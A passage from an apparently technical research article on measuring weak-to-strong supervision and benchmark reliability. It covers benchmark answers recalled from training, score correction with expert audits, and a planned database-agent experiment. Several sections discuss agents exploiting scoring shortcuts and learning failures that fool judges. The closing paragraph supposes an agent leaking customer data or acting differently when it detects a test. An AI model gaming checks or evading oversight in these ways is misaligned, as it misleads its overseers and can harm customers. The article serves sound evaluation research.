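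GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. Such memories can help an agent pass tests that require something the description doesn't mention. On one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that a later version of the software might have added the parameter, and correctly predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

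GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information provided. These tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by about the same amount in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks, so memory didn't necessarily cause the rise. But differences of this size are no longer good evidence of progress, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

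Agents can also find answers while they work, or exploit the way a benchmark produces its scores. In July 2026, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks. They looked for three things: a shortcut that the benchmark left open, evidence that the agent used it, and credit for the result. An invalid submission could also count if the scoring program gave it credit by mistake. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, they calculated

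$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

This resembles the over-reward gap, except that the inflated score comes from the experimenter's ground truth instead of the supervisor.

The problem affected 24 of 36 AutoLab trajectories (66.7%) and 331 of 494 successful attempts at Frontier Science (67.0%). On Frontier Science, agents usually found the paper behind a question and copied its solution instead of deriving it. Those 331 attempts are 34% of all 960 attempts at the benchmark.

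No other group of trajectories had a rate above 21.7%, and five groups had no cases. The rates for five groups, including those from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, come from trajectories that already looked suspicious, so they don't measure how common the problem is on those benchmarks. On 53 trajectories that people had labelled, the language model used to classify them caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine ones.

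In the five cases where Shao and colleagues could measure *G*, it ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are selected cases, not averages, but they show how little of a score may reflect the intended skill. In a test built for the study, an agent had to work out from data which variables caused which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. The score rose from 0.018 to 0.639 when the agent assumed this order. New data from the same program would have the same order, so testing on it wouldn't reveal the trick.

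A scoring procedure can become less reliable even if nobody changes it, because stronger agents find shortcuts that earlier ones missed. Shao and colleagues recommend repeating the audit whenever the agents, tasks or scoring programs change.

### What the remedies cost

No single remedy covers lucky selection, leaked answers and shortcuts in the data:

| Remedy | What it helps to detect or prevent | What it can miss | Main cost |
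|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh tasks | Lucky selection and remembered answers | Shortcuts that the old and new tasks share | Skilled work, and scores that no longer compare with old ones |
| A final set used once | Lucky selection and fitting to earlier scores | Shortcuts present in both sets | Fewer tasks for development |
| Varied conditions | Methods that depend on one dataset or model | Shortcuts common to all the conditions | Several ground truths and more computing |
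| Less detailed scores | Answers disclosed through feedback | Shortcuts that need no feedback | Weak guarantees on small test sets |

Creating fresh tasks takes careful work. For GDPval, OpenAI has experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, which it describes as resource-intensive. Replacing an old benchmark with another built from public code takes fewer resources, but the new tasks may still be flawed. OpenAI later judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro, one such replacement, to be broken.

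A lower score on fresh tasks may reflect harder tasks rather than overfitting. When researchers built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one and 11% to 14% on the other. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this to differences between the old and new images. An experimenter can estimate the effect of such differences by also testing a comparison agent, one that was not selected using the old tasks, on both sets. If the chosen agent falls from 62% to 52% and the comparison agent from 55% to 49%, harder tasks probably account for about six of the chosen agent's ten lost points.

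Reserving a final set of tasks makes each score less precise. For an agent that succeeds 55% of the time, testing on 500 tasks instead of all 1,000 widens the margin of error from about 3.1 to 4.4 percentage points. The reserved set also works as a final test only once. If researchers go back to improve the method after a disappointing result, those tasks have begun to guide development.

Chen and colleagues had agents try to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once for each fault. The researchers used another benchmark to choose between the leading methods. They kept a final test, Petri, out of all selection and used it only on the chosen method. Petri is an automated audit that puts a model through invented conversations. Using several benchmarks mattered, because improvements on a single benchmark didn't carry over to other tests. But building several benchmarks for every skill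 is expensive, and it may be impossible for tasks that few people can judge.

Less detailed feedback is cheap and may cost little in performance. Blum and Hardt's method releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best, which hides the small differences that can disclose individual answers. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, agents that learned only whether each model was a new best did at least as well as agents that received full scores. This also limits how much the final model can depend on the validation set. If the feedback can lead to at most *N* different models, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the error in all their scores on *n* examples is no greater than

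$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Bertran and colleagues calculate an error limit of 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh, given 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and up to seven improvements. Agent benchmarks are usually much smaller. With 200 tasks, the limits would be about 12 and 23 points, compared with a margin of about seven points for 200 fresh tasks used once.

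## How do errors in the ground truth change the measured result?

Errors in the ground truth leave PGR unchanged if they affect the weak model, the student and the ceiling run at the same rates. If the checks pass a larger share of the student's failures than of the other models' failures, PGR can be more than twice its true value. Fresh tasks don't fix this, because the same flawed checks make the same errors on them. Experimenters can correct the scores by having experts judge a random sample of each model's attempts, but a poor check or a small sample makes the correction unreliable.

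### Equal errors cancel

Let *p* be a model's true success rate, *s* the share of its successful attempts that the ground truth passes, and *f* the share of its failed attempts that the ground truth passes. (In Zhou's formula for the over-reward gap, *s* stood for the true success rate.) The measured rate *m* adds the correct passes to the false ones:

$$m = sp + f(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p$$

The following rates are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose the weak model succeeds on 40% of tasks, the student on 50% and the ceiling run on 80%, which gives a true PGR of 0.25. If *s* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.10 for all three, their measured rates are 0.44, 0.525 and 0.78, and

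$$\text{PGR} = \frac{0.525 - 0.44}{0.78 - 0.44} = \frac{0.085}{0.34} = 0.25$$

Subtracting one score from another removes *f*, and the division removes *s* − *f*.

Other measures do change. The student's lead over the weak model shrinks from 10 points to 8.5, which makes it harder to distinguish from noise. If the supervisor's average reward for the student is 0.90, the measured over-reward gap is 0.375 instead of 0.40. This ground truth overstates the success rate of any model that succeeds less than two thirds of the time and understates it for any model above that. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same kind of crossover for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

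### When the errors differ between models

Training on a weak judge's rewards can teach the student to produce plausible failures. If the ground truth shares some of the judge's weaknesses, more of these failures will pass. The table continues the illustration, with *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.10 except where a row gives another value:

| Case | Weak model | Student | Ceiling run | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
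| True success rates | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Equal errors | 0.44 | 0.525 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Student's *f* is 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.625 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Ceiling run's *f* is 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.525 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Student's *s* is 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.475 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

When the student's false-pass rate rises to 0.30, its measured success rate is 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.50, or 0.625. PGR more than doubles, although the student is no better at the task. The measured over-reward gap falls to 0.275, so both measures make weak supervision look better than it is.

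The ceiling run could have a high false-pass rate for a different reason. It trains on the ground truth itself, so it can learn which failures pass. That would lower PGR to about 0.22. The effect is smaller because *f* applies only to failures, and the ceiling run fails 20% of the time, while the student fails 50% of the time.

False-pass rates can rise much further than this when a checker supplies the training reward. In one of Wang's pairings, the 3B judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller model's wrong answers at the start and 86% late in training. Hidden tests are probably harder to fool than an AI judge, so these figures show a risk for the ceiling run but don't estimate its size.

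The last row of the table shows the opposite problem, where the ground truth rejects more of the student's correct work. This could happen if the student finds solutions that the test writer didn't foresee, or changes how it presents its answers. Wang found such errors after some models changed their answer format. Of 300 answers that the judges accepted but the answer-checking program marked wrong, the program misread 17, and 12 of those came from a single pairing of model and judge.

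An error in the ground truth changes PGR more when the gap between floor and ceiling is narrow. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the gap was only 4.7 percentage points, so a one-point error in the score of the method with a critic would move its PGR from 0.45 to about 0.24 or 0.67. Comparing final answers with a reference is fairly reliable, but hidden tests or state checks with the error rates found in published audits would be too inaccurate to measure PGR across such a narrow gap.

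### Correcting a score with an audited sample

If experts judge a random sample of a model's attempts, the experimenter can estimate *s* and *f* and solve the first equation for *p*:

$$\hat p = \frac{m - \hat f}{\hat s - \hat f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Rogan and Gladen developed it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) for use in medicine, where the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have the disease. Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges, and the algebra is the same for a hidden test suite or a state check.

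Suppose the student with the high false-pass rate makes 1,000 attempts, of which 625 pass. Experts judge 200 of the attempts, drawn at random:

| Experts' verdict | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 95 | 5 |
| Failure | 30 | 70 |

The estimates are *s* = 95/100 and *f* = 30/100, so the corrected rate is (0.625 − 0.30)/0.65, or 0.50. The same correction gives 0.40 and 0.80 for the other two models, and PGR returns to 0.25.

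Each model needs its own audit. If the experimenter audits only the weak model and applies its *s* and *f* to all three, the correction subtracts one constant from every score and divides the results by another. Both operations cancel in PGR, so it stays at 0.54.

In a simple comparison of two models, a shared correction can be worse than none. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge two smaller models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a shared Rogan–Gladen correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (*s* − *f* = 0.09) than for Qwen (0.38).

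*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that doesn't estimate *s* and *f* separately. For a success rate, the method takes the check's pass rate on the unaudited attempts and subtracts the check's average error on the audited ones. In the example, the check passed 125 of the 200 audited attempts and the experts passed 100, so the average error is 0.125. If 62.5% of the other 800 attempts passed the check, the corrected rate is 0.625 − 0.125, or 0.50.

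A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the check counts:

$$\hat p = \bar y + \lambda\,(m_{\text{unaudited}} - m_{\text{audited}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the success rate on the audited sample as judged by experts, and the two values of *m* are the check's pass rates on the unaudited and audited attempts. Setting λ to 0 ignores the check, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. PPI++ picks the value of λ that should make the estimate most precise.

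Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Their formulas give these 95% margins for the illustration, with 200 of 1,000 attempts audited:

| Method | Weak model (*f* = 0.10) | Student (*f* = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' verdicts alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.9 points |
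| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.0 points | ±9.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points | ±6.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.5 points | ±5.5 points |

For the student, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the check. Lee and colleagues found the same when they tested seven real AI judges on human preferences between chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat the human labels alone. With PPI++ and 200 audited attempts for each model, the corrected PGR in the illustration would be 0.25, with a margin of error of about 0.16. That is precise enough to reject the raw figure of 0.54, but not to distinguish 0.25 from 0.35.

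Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if an AI judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's scores with expert labels can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

### Which attempts to audit

Prediction-powered inference requires the audited set to be a random sample of the attempts it corrects. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction also works when the audited set has a different share of successes from the attempts being corrected, as long as *s* and *f* are the same in both. But training can change *s* and *f*, so with either method, an audit of an early checkpoint may be wrong for a later one.

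An experimenter may prefer to audit equal numbers of passes and fails, so that the sample contains enough of both. The results then need weights, as they do when an auditor reads extra flagged attempts. Suppose experts judge 100 of the student's passes and find 76 real successes, then judge 100 of its fails and find seven. Estimating *s* and *f* directly from these 200 attempts gives 0.92 and 0.21, and a "corrected" success rate of 0.59. Weighting the two groups gives the right answer:

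$$0.625 \times 0.76 + 0.375 \times 0.07 \approx 0.50$$

Auditing only the passes would show that 24% of them are false, but not how much correct work the check rejected. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 0.475 to 0.85. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* describes this as the usual situation in medical testing, where doctors tend to confirm only positive results.

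### When the correction becomes unstable

The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by *s* − *f*, so it becomes unstable when the check passes failures almost as often as successes. Suppose *s* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.85. A model that succeeds half the time has a measured rate of 0.90. The corrected rate depends heavily on the audit's estimate of *f*:

| Estimated *f* | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.62 |
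| 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 0.88 | 0.29 |
| 0.91 | −0.25 |

An audit that included 100 failures could easily produce any of these estimates. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a corrected rate below 0 or above 1 means the estimates of *s* and *f* are incompatible with the measured rate. When *s* equals *f*, no correction is possible, because the measured rate is the same whatever the true rate is.

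The rate of a rare event is hard to estimate even with an accurate check. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The error is this large mostly because the test's false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. An experimenter who uses a monitoring program to estimate how often an agent deletes data would face the same problem. Some researchers replace negative corrected estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does, but such a zero doesn't show that the behaviour never happens.

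PPI++ is less affected by a poor check because it gives the check less weight and relies more on the experts, but it still needs enough labels. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) found that when there were very few human labels, prediction-powered inference was sometimes worse than using those labels alone. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, describes software that reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo also suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. In the illustration, this value is 0.70 for the weak model but only 0.45 for the student.

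Even separate audits don't guarantee a good estimate. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

A judge that agrees closely with experts can still rank models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that is right 90% of the time can overstate one model's score by 10 points and understate another's by 10. The judge is therefore certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

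All these methods also treat the experts' verdicts as correct. Suppose the experts accept 10% of the student's failures but none of the other models'. The student's corrected rate would be 0.55, and PGR would be about 0.38 instead of 0.25. A larger audit would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

### A planned experiment: an agent that edits a database

Suppose a team plans to train a coding agent to edit a company's customer database, with a smaller model as the judge. A typical task is to merge duplicate accounts and update the program that reads them. The agent writes a script and runs it on a copy of the database. The judge reads the request, the script and the agent's closing message, and gives a reward of 0 or 1. It has no access to the tests or the database.

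Four models attempt the same 1,000 new tasks: the smaller model, the strong model before training, the student and the ceiling run. The strong model's score before training gives the starting value for the over-reward gap. One group of people writes the tests and state checks used to train the ceiling run and another group writes those used for scoring, so the ceiling run has less opportunity to learn the flaws in the scoring checks.

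Each source of ground truth supports a different claim:

| Claim | Source | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The script works on other data | Hidden tests on new databases with empty fields, unusual names and very large tables | Kinds of data that the test writer didn't consider |
| The agent made the required change and no others | Comparison of the database before and after | Temporary changes, unless the team also checks the log of every database command |
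| The agent notices misleading records | Planted pairs of accounts that look like duplicates but belong to different people | Misleading records of other kinds |
| A database engineer would accept the work | Expert audit | Faults that the engineers overlook |

An attempt counts as a success only if it passes both the hidden tests and the state check. Requiring both reduces false passes but increases false fails. If the tests pass 97% of correct work, the state check passes 98%, and their errors are independent, about 95% of correct work passes both. The planted accounts appear in a separate set of tasks with their own score, because noticing one kind of trap is different from completing ordinary work.

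The team draws 200 of the 1,000 tasks at random, and engineers judge every model's attempt at each one. Using the same tasks for all models keeps differences in task difficulty from affecting the comparison. The engineers don't see the model's name, the reward or the automatic checks' verdicts, and they run the script before they read the agent's explanation.

Engineers also read some attempts chosen because the sources disagree on them, such as those that the judge accepted and the state check rejected. These attempts can reveal faults in the checks, but the team leaves them out of the estimates of *s* and *f* because they aren't a random sample. If the team repairs a check after seeing the audit, it rescores all four models and draws a new sample. It needs the new sample because the correction is valid only if the check's verdicts don't depend on the audited data (*Demystifying Prediction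 Powered Inference*, 2026).

The team chooses its correction method before it sees any scores. It then reports the raw pass rate, *s*, *f* and the corrected rate for each model, with intervals, and calculates PGR and the over-reward gap from the corrected rates. If *s* − *f* is small for any model, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the method that gives the most favourable result.

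Some failures would get past the tests, the state check and the engineers, and would count as successes in every reported number. A script might work on the copy but block other users when it runs on a busy live database, or make next year's changes harder. The agent might send customer data to an outside server, which no comparison of databases would reveal. If 1% of the student's attempts involved misconduct, there would be about a 13% chance that none of its 200 audited attempts did, and the engineers might miss the misconduct even if it were there. The agent might also recognise the test environment and behave differently on the live database, in which case even perfectly corrected scores would describe only its behaviour under test.
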